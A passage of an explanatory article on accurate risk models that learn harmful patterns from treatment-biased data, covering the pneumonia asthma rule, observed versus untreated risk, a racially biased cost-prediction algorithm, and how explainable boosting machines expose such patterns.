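# Accurate models that learn the wrong lesson from biased data, and how to inspect and repair them

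## A pneumonia model that counted asthma as protection

A predictive model uses facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, to estimate an outcome, such as death. Machine learning fits such models to records of past cases. Those records reflect how people acted, including which patients doctors treated most intensively, and the model learns the effects of those actions too. It can therefore predict very accurately and still contain associations that would harm people if someone acted on them. Researchers have studied this problem longest in medicine, and the best-known example comes from the 1990s, when models of pneumonia patients linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

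### The Pittsburgh project

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to find out which patients with community-acquired pneumonia (pneumonia caught outside a hospital) doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a group of clinicians from a pneumonia outcomes study and machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The possible savings were large, since inpatient care cost on average 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). A doctor who was unsure whether to admit a patient would consult a model that predicted the patient's risk, then send the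 patient home if the risk was low and admit them if it was high.

The group fitted many kinds of model to the same records. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, multiplies each feature of the patient by a weight and adds up the results. A rule learner searches for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, then the risk is low", and a set of these rules votes on each case. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple computing units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. The best neural model in the 2005 paper averaged ten networks with 15,104 connection weights each, none of which has a medical meaning on its own.

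### How to score a risk model

Modelers usually fit a model to part of their records, the training data, and test it on the rest, the held-out data. Held-out accuracy is how well the model predicts the held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data. Testing on held-out data reveals when a model has only memorized its training cases.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a model when the outcome is rare. About 10% of the held-out patients in Ambrosino and colleagues' data died, so a model that labeled everyone low-risk would be right about 90% of the time. One of their rule sets labeled almost everyone low-risk and was correct for 89.9% of patients, but 422 of those it labeled low-risk died. Another was correct for only 44.6%, but 15 of the 1,521 patients it labeled low-risk died, about the 1% death rate that the clinicians were willing to accept.

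The project's later comparisons used the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk of death should die. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. The project trained its best neural network to rank patients by risk instead of estimating each patient's probability of death. Log loss is sensitive to both ranking and calibration. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model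 gave to what actually happened, averaged over all cases. Lower values are better, and confident mistakes raise it the most. For example, a patient who dies contributes a loss of 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% risk of death, but 2.30 if it predicted 10%.

Logistic regression adds up risk on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the outcome:

log(p/(1−p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

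Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −1 to about 27%, and −2.2 to about 10%. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to about 23%. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the model adds the weight if the patient has the condition and adds nothing otherwise. A hypothetical weight of −0.5 on asthma would lower a 10% risk to about 6%.

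### The asthma rule

The most commonly repeated account comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had trained neural networks for the project two decades earlier. According to the paper, they were the most accurate models the team could build. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another their advantage was about 0.02.

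The rule learner was less accurate, but people could read its output. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed the rule to the doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. In the 2015 version of the explanation, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

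If so, the rule described the records correctly but would be dangerous to use for admissions. A hospital that relied on a model containing it would be more likely to send asthmatic patients home for treatment, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

A shortcut is a feature or pattern that predicts the label (here, the recorded outcome) in the collected data for reasons that do not hold where people will use the model. The asthma pattern is a shortcut. It would reappear in every new group of patients whose doctors gave asthmatics the same special care, whereas a chance correlation tends to vanish in new records.

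### Why the team set the neural network aside

Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural network itself. The team inferred it: the network had learned from the same kind of records and predicted better than the rules, so it had almost certainly picked up anything that strong. Caruana and colleagues list several repairs that were available at the time. The team could have retrained the network without asthmatic patients, or removed asthma from its inputs. It could also have relabeled every asthmatic patient in the training data as a death, which would have raised their predicted risk at the price of confusing the care people received with whether they died. (Caruana was less confident about one of these by 2017, when he wrote that removing such variables from the data does not solve the problem.)

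The deciding concern was that a more accurate model could have learned other patterns like the asthma one that no rule revealed. The rule learner had exposed the asthma problem more or less by luck. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. A researcher who suspects a feature can change its value and see how the prediction changes, but this helps much less with features, or combinations of features, that nobody suspects. The worry turned out to be reasonable, since a readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the project's data in 2015 also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

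Logistic regression had learned the asthma association too. The team still found it acceptable because the association was contained in one visible weight, which anyone could change from negative to zero or positive. The other weights could be inspected in the same way. Since both models had made the error, the choice depended on whether a doctor could check the whole model for similar errors before it affected any patient.

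### What the project's own papers record

The 2015 paper appeared about twenty years after the events, and the project's own papers confirm only parts of the story. They describe two datasets, which retellings tend to merge.

| | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 14,199, all inpatients, from 78 US hospitals, 1987–88 | 2,287 inpatients and outpatients, from five US and Canadian institutions, 1991–94 |
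| Training / held-out cases | 9,847 / 4,352 | 1,601 / 686 |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | "Dire outcome": death within 30 days, intensive care for certain emergencies, or a severe complication |
| Neural network against logistic regression | AUC higher by about 0.02 | AUC 0.863 against 0.774 |

The large accuracy gap between the well-known figures of 0.86 and 0.77 probably belongs to a different prediction task from the asthma rule. Those figures match the smaller dataset, where the models predicted dire outcomes and not death alone. The asthma rule concerns death, and the 2015 model found the same association in the larger dataset, so the rule probably came from there. The smaller dataset is also a less likely source because its dire outcomes included admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, so sending asthmatic patients there would, if anything, have made them look worse.

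By giving up the neural network, the team probably lost some accuracy, but much less than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Cooper and colleagues report that logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 cases but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, and they suggest that their way of selecting variables may have caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851 on the same test, not significantly different from the best network's 0.863. On the larger dataset, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models by the death rate among patients each model expected to survive. All eight were within one percentage point of each other.

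The asthma rule does not appear in any of the three papers. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the 47 attributes available to the rule learner, but neither of their two example rules involves it. In the 1997 study, the rule learner generated 738 candidate rules, and the final rule sets used 41 of the 46 variables on average. Asthma very likely appeared in some of those sets, but the paper does not include the rules. In the 2005 paper, neither the final rules nor the logistic regression used asthma. The rule's absence from the papers is only weak evidence against the story, since methods papers rarely print hundreds of rules, and the 2015 model independently found the association in the same 14,199 patients.

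The explanation is less well supported than the association. None of the three papers compares how often asthmatic and other patients went to intensive care, and Caruana's wording has varied. In the 2015 account, asthmatic patients "usually" went directly to intensive care. In the 2017 account, the doctors thought that hospitals had probably admitted these patients at once, "possibly even" to intensive care, and that people with asthma also notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. The introduction to a later interview with Caruana in the North Carolina Medical Journal mentions prompt care-seeking and high-quality treatment but not intensive care. These explanations are compatible, but nobody on the project seems to have published a test of any of them.

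The 1997 paper supports the reasoning behind the decision to reject the network but doesn't record the decision itself. Cooper and colleagues considered it a weakness of neural networks that people can't easily inspect what a trained network has learned, or modify it to include medical knowledge missing from the training data. In the 2005 paper, Caruana and his co-authors instead recommended seeking the highest possible predictive performance. They estimated that following their best neural network could cut hospital admissions from 59.2% of patients to 42.6%, and save about $1.5 billion a year (in 1994 dollars) among US emergency-department patients. They called these results preliminary, and they mentioned neither the asthma rule nor a decision against using networks on patients. The account of that decision rests on the recollection of Caruana, who was there, and his later co-authors.

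The researchers did recognize the general danger in print. Ambrosino and colleagues warned in 1995 that learning a model only from inpatients means assuming that people with a very low death rate in hospital would not die more often at home. The 1997 paper states the same assumption and explains that the ideal data will probably never exist, because a trial would have to assign some severely ill patients to home treatment at random, which would be unethical. By 2005 the researchers had data on outpatients, but they still had to assume that hospital patients whom the network would have sent home would have had the same outcome there. They argued that this assumption was easier to accept because the network would send home only patients at very low risk. The asthma case weakens that argument, since intensive treatment can be what makes a patient's recorded risk so low. Of the 394 held-out patients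 whom the network would have sent home, doctors had treated 132 in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how those 132 would have fared at home.

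## Stating what the prediction is for, and why test accuracy cannot check it

The pneumonia researchers wanted to know how patients would fare at home, but most of their records showed how patients had fared in hospital. No test score could have revealed that mismatch. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model before people act on its predictions, therefore starts by writing down the decision the model will inform and the quantity that decision requires. For the pneumonia model, that quantity was the patient's risk of death if the doctor sent them home.

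### Observed and untreated risk

Observed risk is how often the outcome occurred in the records, given the care patients received. Untreated risk is how often the outcome would occur without the treatment the doctor is deciding about, for instance if every patient went home with ordinary care. An "untreated" patient may therefore still be taking antibiotics at home.

In the usual notation, X is a patient's known features and Y is the recorded outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival). Y(0) is the outcome the same patient would have had without the treatment, which nobody can observe for a patient who received it. Observed risk is E[Y | X], the average of Y among patients with features X, and untreated risk is E[Y(0) | X]. The two differ because past decisions affected the recorded outcomes, a problem that Zhang and Coston (2026) call "decision dependency" in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*.

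Observed risk is an average over the treatments that people received:

observed risk = (share treated × risk among the treated) + (share not treated × risk among the rest)

The shares depend on doctors' habits, so observed risk can change while the disease stays the same. Observed risk equals untreated risk only if nobody received the treatment, or if the treatment made no difference on average to those who received it.

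People often use a prediction of risk when some people start treatment as if it were a prediction of risk without treatment. QRISK3 is a British model that predicts a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. British guidelines tell doctors to consider statins, which lower that risk, for anyone whose QRISK score is above 10%, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*. The developers of QRISK3 used records of people who were not taking statins at the start, but they ignored whether those people began taking them later. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the model therefore predicts risk in a population where some people start statins. If statins work, that risk is lower than the risk without them, and a doctor who overlooks the difference may treat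 too few people. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that anyone who uses a risk model to choose whom to treat implicitly assumes that it predicts untreated risk.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, and its doctors gave aggressive care to most of those with asthma.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
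| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No asthma, ordinary care | 9,000 | 990 | 11% |
| Asthma, aggressive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Asthma, ordinary care | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All with asthma | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

Suppose also that the 100 asthmatic patients who got ordinary care were no more or less ill than the other 900. Then 20% is the risk that all 1,000 would have faced under ordinary care. (With real records, this supposition is the hard part.)

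The observed risk for asthmatic patients is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Their odds of death, p/(1−p), are 0.56 times those of patients without asthma, but under ordinary care they would be 2.02 times as high. The doctors' treatment habits therefore reverse the sign of asthma's weight in a logistic regression, from about +0.70 when the model predicts risk under ordinary care to about −0.58 when it predicts observed risk.

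If the hospital used the first model to admit only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it would send every asthmatic patient home and admit everyone else. With ordinary care at home, about 200 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients would die instead of 65.

### Why the dangerous model scores better

Take a group of patients whom the model cannot tell apart, such as the asthmatic patients in the example. A fraction p of them died, and the model predicts the same risk q for each. The average log loss for the group is

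L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and its slope is

L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when q = p. Since p is the death rate in the records, the best possible prediction is the observed risk. The formula does not account for which treatment each patient received.

In the example, p is 0.065. A model that predicts 6.5% has an average loss of about 0.241 per asthmatic patient, and one that predicts 20% has an average loss of about 0.313. The second model has a lower loss on each death (1.61 against 2.73) but a higher loss on each of the 935 survivors (0.22 against 0.07), and its average is higher because survivors far outnumber deaths.

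The model that predicts observed risk also scores better on the other measures. The model that predicts 20% looks badly calibrated, because it predicts 200 deaths among the asthmatic patients and the records contain 65. If asthma were the only feature, its AUC would be 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, against 0.521 for the model that predicts observed risk. Across all 10,000 patients, the log losses are close, at 0.343 and 0.336 respectively, because nine in ten patients have no asthma and both models give them the same prediction. Two models with similar overall scores can therefore lead a hospital to treat one group very differently.

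Held-out data don't help, because they come from the same hospital. If the modelers set aside a random third of the records, about 90% of the asthmatic patients in it will also have received aggressive care, and about 6.5% of them will have died. Collecting more records only makes the estimate of 6.5% more precise. Testing on later patients is a stricter check. In a second case study, Caruana and colleagues trained a model of hospital readmission on patients from 2011–2012 and tested it on patients from 2013. But that test would not reveal a treatment habit that lasted through all three years.

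Records from another hospital might at least raise a suspicion. If doctors there gave aggressive care to only half their asthmatic patients, and everything else were the same, the observed risk would be 12.5%, so predictions of 6.5% and 20% would both look wrong.

Changing the loss function doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, note that squared error leads a model toward the mean of the outcome and absolute error toward the median. Both summarize the recorded outcomes, so both depend on the care those patients received.

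### The same model for an insurer and a triage nurse

Whether the prediction of 6.5% is a mistake depends on who uses it. Caruana's slide presentation *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* describes a pneumonia model that links asthma and several other conditions, including heart disease, with lower risk. He calls the model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but writes that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

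An insurer forecasting deaths among next year's patients needs to know what will happen under the usual care. In the invented example, it should expect about 65 deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients (6.5%), and a "repaired" model that predicted 200 would be too high by 135. A doctor who has already sent an asthmatic patient to intensive care can use a similar figure when the family asks about the patient's chances, though the exact one is the 5% risk for patients who got aggressive care. A triage nurse needs to know the patient's risk without that care, which is 20%, more than three times the observed 6.5%.

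The insurer's use is safe only if the forecast does not affect anyone's care. If the insurer refused to pay for hospital stays when the predicted risk was low, it would be making the nurse's decision with the wrong number. An auditor should therefore record what people will do differently because of the prediction, since a job title or a general purpose such as "risk assessment" is not enough to determine which quantity they need.

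### Writing the quantity down precisely

When treatment can begin after the prediction, observed and untreated risk are two of several quantities a model could predict. Van Geloven and colleagues distinguish four, each with a different value for the same patient.

| Quantity | What the model predicts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed risk ("ignore treatment") | The event happens, whether or not treatment starts | Heart attack or stroke, where some people start statins |
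| Composite | Either the event happens or treatment starts | Cardiovascular death, a heart attack, or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart |
| While untreated | The event happens before treatment starts | Death on the waiting list for a liver transplant |
| Untreated risk ("hypothetical") | The event would happen if treatment never started | Natural pregnancy without IVF |

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that only untreated risk can inform a decision to start the treatment. The other three kinds of prediction are accurate only where doctors treat patients much as they did in the original records, so a model that changes how doctors treat patients makes its own predictions wrong. The "dire outcome" in the smaller Pittsburgh dataset was partly a composite of this kind, since it included some admissions to intensive care.

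Untreated risk is also a limited guide to treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes models that predict risk under each possible decision from rules that choose patients by the expected effect of treatment. In the invented example, aggressive care lowers an asthmatic patient's risk from 20% to 5%. Another patient might also have an untreated risk of 20%, but from a terminal illness, and the same care would not lower it. A hospital with one bed left could not use untreated risk alone to choose between them. Untreated risk is more useful for deciding whom to send home, since a patient whose untreated risk is already close to zero has little to gain from treatment.

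The review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* found that most available models in that field estimate prognosis under the care patients actually received, and it warns against using them to choose treatments.

Recent evidence also suggests that modelers cannot leave this step to software. Zhang and Coston asked large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Child welfare staff, for example, decide whether to investigate a report about a child, so they need to know the child's risk if they do not investigate. But the records include many children whom an investigation and services may have helped. The prompts described the task and the data, with varying amounts of added guidance.

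Without guidance, none of the six models the researchers tested in August 2026 wrote code for the right quantity in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models tested in September did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt stated the quantity, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100% across the study. In 86 of the newer models' 150 unguided child-welfare responses, the text included the fact that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. An LLM scored the responses, and the researchers checked its labels against their own manual assessments.

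### When the label measures the wrong thing

In the pneumonia case, death was the right outcome to predict, and the trouble came from the care patients received beforehand. A model can also predict an outcome that poorly represents what the decision requires. The best-documented case involves US health systems' programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for them.

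Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their later costs and health records.

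The algorithm's cost predictions were close to unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to barriers such as transport and work, and to how the health system treats Black patients and the distrust that results.

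The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients whom the hospital automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, with the same method but different labels, and tested them on the remaining third. The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the patients each model ranked in the top 3% by risk.

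| Training label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label. A developer would therefore choose the cost model after comparing all three on held-out costs, but the health model after comparing them on chronic conditions. Test accuracy cannot show which label is right, for the same reason it cannot show whether a hospital needs predictions of observed or untreated risk. The label also affects every part of a model, so correcting one term, as someone might for asthma, would not have fixed this algorithm.

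Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Chen and colleagues point out that providers use diagnosis codes for billing and that facilities have incentives to report too many or too few. If doctors miss more illness in patients who get less care, the count would understate the racial gap. The laboratory and blood-pressure measurements support the main finding, since Black patients also had more severe diabetes and hypertension than White patients with the same score. The first kind of error could also have occurred here. If the program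 had improved the health of the people it enrolled, high-scoring patients would have looked healthier than they would have been without it. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks for this and ruled out a large effect. They did not test the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the program.

### What happened after the cost study

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the procedure. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a first experiment on existing data, before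 any release to hospitals. It shows how much a new label can change the scores, but not whether patients did better.

The paper did not name the product, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as coming from Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive and asked the company to either prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

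Another vendor, Milliman (2020), applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no indication of racial bias. Milliman was testing its own products, but it did check their scores against health.

Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) presents two algorithms that could make payments to Medicare Advantage plans fairer to minority groups. These private plans account for more than $450 billion in spending a year, and a risk-adjustment algorithm determines how much each receives. Changing the label to a measure of health, as in the care-management case, is a less obvious repair here because the payments are meant to cover costs. Chen and colleagues likewise say that developers who care most about need should choose a different outcome, while those who want to predict cost can build fairness requirements into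 the model's objective.

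## Fitting a model whose terms can be read

Once an auditor knows which quantity the decision requires, the next step is to see what the model has learned from the records. This is easiest when the model is a sum of parts, each simple enough to plot. Logistic regression is such a sum, but it gives each feature a single weight, so the log-odds can only rise or fall in a straight line as the feature increases. A straight line fits poorly for a feature like body temperature, where very low and very high values are both dangerous. In the Pittsburgh project, medical experts worked around this by dividing each numerical feature into ranges, ten for age, so that each range could have its own weight.

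A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the straight lines with curves learned from the data:

log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant, the intercept. Each f is a shape function, a curve showing how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds at each of its values. A plain GAM has no way to represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Modelers can add pairwise terms for this:

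log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A pairwise term is a function of two features. An auditor can view it as a heat map with one feature on each axis. "Term" here means either a single-feature curve or a pairwise function. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM, usually with some pairwise terms, whose functions are built from many small decision trees. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data in 2015 was an EBM.

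### How an EBM learns its curves

EBMs use boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. Its EBM predicts where an earthquake would make the ground spread sideways, but the steps are the same for pneumonia.

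1. The software divides each numerical feature into bins and treats all values in a bin alike. It usually allows at most 255 or 511 bins, according to Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*.
2. Every patient starts with the same prediction, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. If 10.9% of patients died, this is about −2.1. The error is then 0.89 for each patient who died and −0.11 for each survivor.
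3. The algorithm fits a small decision tree to these errors using one feature, such as age. With a limit of three leaves, the tree can split age into at most three ranges and assign a number to each. The algorithm multiplies these numbers by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and adds them to the model.
4. It recalculates the errors, fits a tree to the next feature, and continues until every feature has had a turn. Then it starts again. Hsiao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds, but stopped if predictions on a separate validation set had not improved for 50 rounds.
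5. Each tree depends on only one feature, so the algorithm can add up all the trees for age into a single curve, with one number per bin.
6. The algorithm then looks for interactions. For every possible pair of features, it fits a two-feature tree to the remaining errors. It keeps the pairs that reduce the errors most and trains their terms in rotation too.
7. Finally, it centers each term by subtracting the term's average over the training data and adding that average to the intercept.

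With the small learning rate in step 4, the order of the features makes little difference. If each tree made a large correction, the first feature in the rotation could absorb effects that belong to later ones.

Without centering, the curves would have no fixed height. Someone could raise the age curve by 2 everywhere and lower the asthma term by 2, and every prediction would stay the same. With centering, a value above zero means that the term adds more to the log-odds than it does on average. Deleting a centered term also leaves the model's average log-odds unchanged.

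Modelers usually add bagging, which means training the whole model many times on different random samples of the training records and averaging the resulting curves. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times for pneumonia. With 46 features, 5,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, an EBM would contain 23 million single-feature trees, but an auditor would still have only 46 curves to read, plus the pairwise terms. The pneumonia model had ten pairwise terms, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

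### From terms to a probability

To make a prediction, the model looks up the patient's value on each graph and adds the results. The numbers below are invented. The asthma term comes from the earlier hospital example, where 10% of patients had asthma and asthma had a weight of −0.58 in a model of observed risk. Centering turns that weight into −0.52 for patients with asthma and +0.06 for everyone else.

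| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| Intercept | −2.20 |
| Age 84 | +0.30 |
| Asthma: yes | −0.52 |
| Breathing rate 36 | +0.60 |
| Age 84 with breathing rate 36 | +0.10 |
| Total | −1.72 |

The probability is 1/(1 + e^1.72), or about 15.2%. For a patient who differs only in not having asthma, the total is −1.14 and the probability is 24.2%. The table shows the full calculation, so an auditor can see exactly how much asthma lowered the prediction.

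### What readability costs in accuracy

The additive models were the most accurate that Caruana and colleagues tested on the pneumonia data. Chang, Tan and colleagues later repeated the comparison in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), using five random splits of the same 14,199 patients and an EBM without pairwise terms. The table shows the AUC for each model.

| Model | Pneumonia (2015) | Pneumonia (2021) | Hospital readmission (2015) |
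| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.837 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.780 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.858 | not tested | 0.783 |

A random forest averages many large decision trees, and the boosted trees here could combine several features freely, so neither lets anyone plot the effect of one feature separately. The differences in AUC are small. In 2021, the standard deviation of AUC across splits was 0.006 for the EBM and 0.008 for the boosted trees, larger than the gap between their averages. The advantage over logistic regression is larger, and much of it seems to come from the curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the original numbers with the experts' age ranges and other cut-offs, their additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

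Additive models are sometimes less accurate than other models. Across the ten datasets that Chang and colleagues used, the EBM and the boosted trees had the same average AUC, 0.866. But on one of them, a set of intensive-care records called MIMIC-II, a random forest scored 0.860 and the EBM 0.834. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Additive Models* that an EBM's typical error on California house prices was about 13% larger than an ordinary neural network's. Hsiao and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.88 for their EBM, 0.89 for a random forest and 0.92 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. They tuned XGBoost but left the EBM at its default settings, which may have widened the gap.

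The most accurate models have also changed. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model, including the EBM, on 51 datasets. When several tuned versions of each model were averaged, the best neural networks equaled or beat boosted trees. On smaller datasets the leaders were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a huge number of other tables, often synthetic ones. Such a network takes the labeled records and the new case together as input and makes a prediction without further training.

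These models have since taken the lead on the whole benchmark, which uses Elo ratings to estimate how often one model will beat another. In the 2026 ranking printed in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the top foundation model scored 1,957 and the best boosted trees 1,411, so the foundation model should win about 96% of their comparisons. No version of the EBM is among the 35 highest-rated entries. Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model with a low rating may be only slightly less accurate. Still, anyone who chooses a readable model in 2026 probably gives up more accuracy on a typical dataset than the pneumonia results suggest.

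When the records reflect treatment, some of that loss could arise because a complex model captures doctors' habits more precisely. Held-out tests measure how well a model predicts observed risk, which includes the effects of those habits. An auditor can also fit an EBM to the same records as a diagnostic, even if a hospital plans to use another model.

### Smooth curves and jumps

Before EBMs, most modelers fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made by joining short polynomial pieces. A penalty on sharp bends keeps a spline from following random noise, but it can also remove real jumps. Trees produce step-shaped curves, so they can represent a sudden change between neighboring values.

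An auditor often needs to find sudden changes, because they tend to come from human decisions. The MIMIC-II records include a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Chang and colleagues found that the EBM's risk curve drops sharply at 332. Their spline could not fit so narrow a drop, so it bent across the whole region from 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk of patients whose measured values fell in that range.

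This is hard to detect from test accuracy. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that their spline model of pneumonia was closer in accuracy to logistic regression than to their tree-based model. But Chang and colleagues, using different spline software, got an AUC of 0.852 on the same data, almost identical to the EBM's 0.853.

Trees can make the opposite mistake. For systolic blood pressure in MIMIC-II, the EBM shows dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute them to treatment thresholds, since patients just above a round number may get more aggressive care. In a separate experiment, they kept the patients' features but replaced the outcomes with ones generated from a smooth spline model. The tree-based methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175, though the true curve had neither. The dips at those two values in the real data are therefore weaker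 evidence of treatment thresholds than they first appear.

The same experiment used five kinds of generating model on six datasets to measure how closely each algorithm recovered the true curves. The researchers scaled the scores from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best and took each algorithm's worst result on each dataset. FLAM, a method that favors flat stretches with occasional jumps, had the highest average, 54. A version of XGBoost restricted to one feature per tree averaged 52, the EBM 38 and the splines 35. Chang and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs overall, because they combine high accuracy with a good record of exposing anomalies. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop EBMs. An auditor who finds an important pattern with an EBM has good reason to refit the data with another GAM algorithm and see whether the pattern remains.

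### Features that carry the same information

When two features are correlated, the data may not determine how much of an effect belongs to each. Suppose a hospital records a history of asthma and a prescription for an inhaler, and every patient has either both or neither. If the combined effect is −0.58, the model could assign all of it to asthma, all of it to the inhaler, −0.29 to each, or even −1.00 to one and +0.42 to the other. All four versions make the same predictions for these patients, but their graphs look different.

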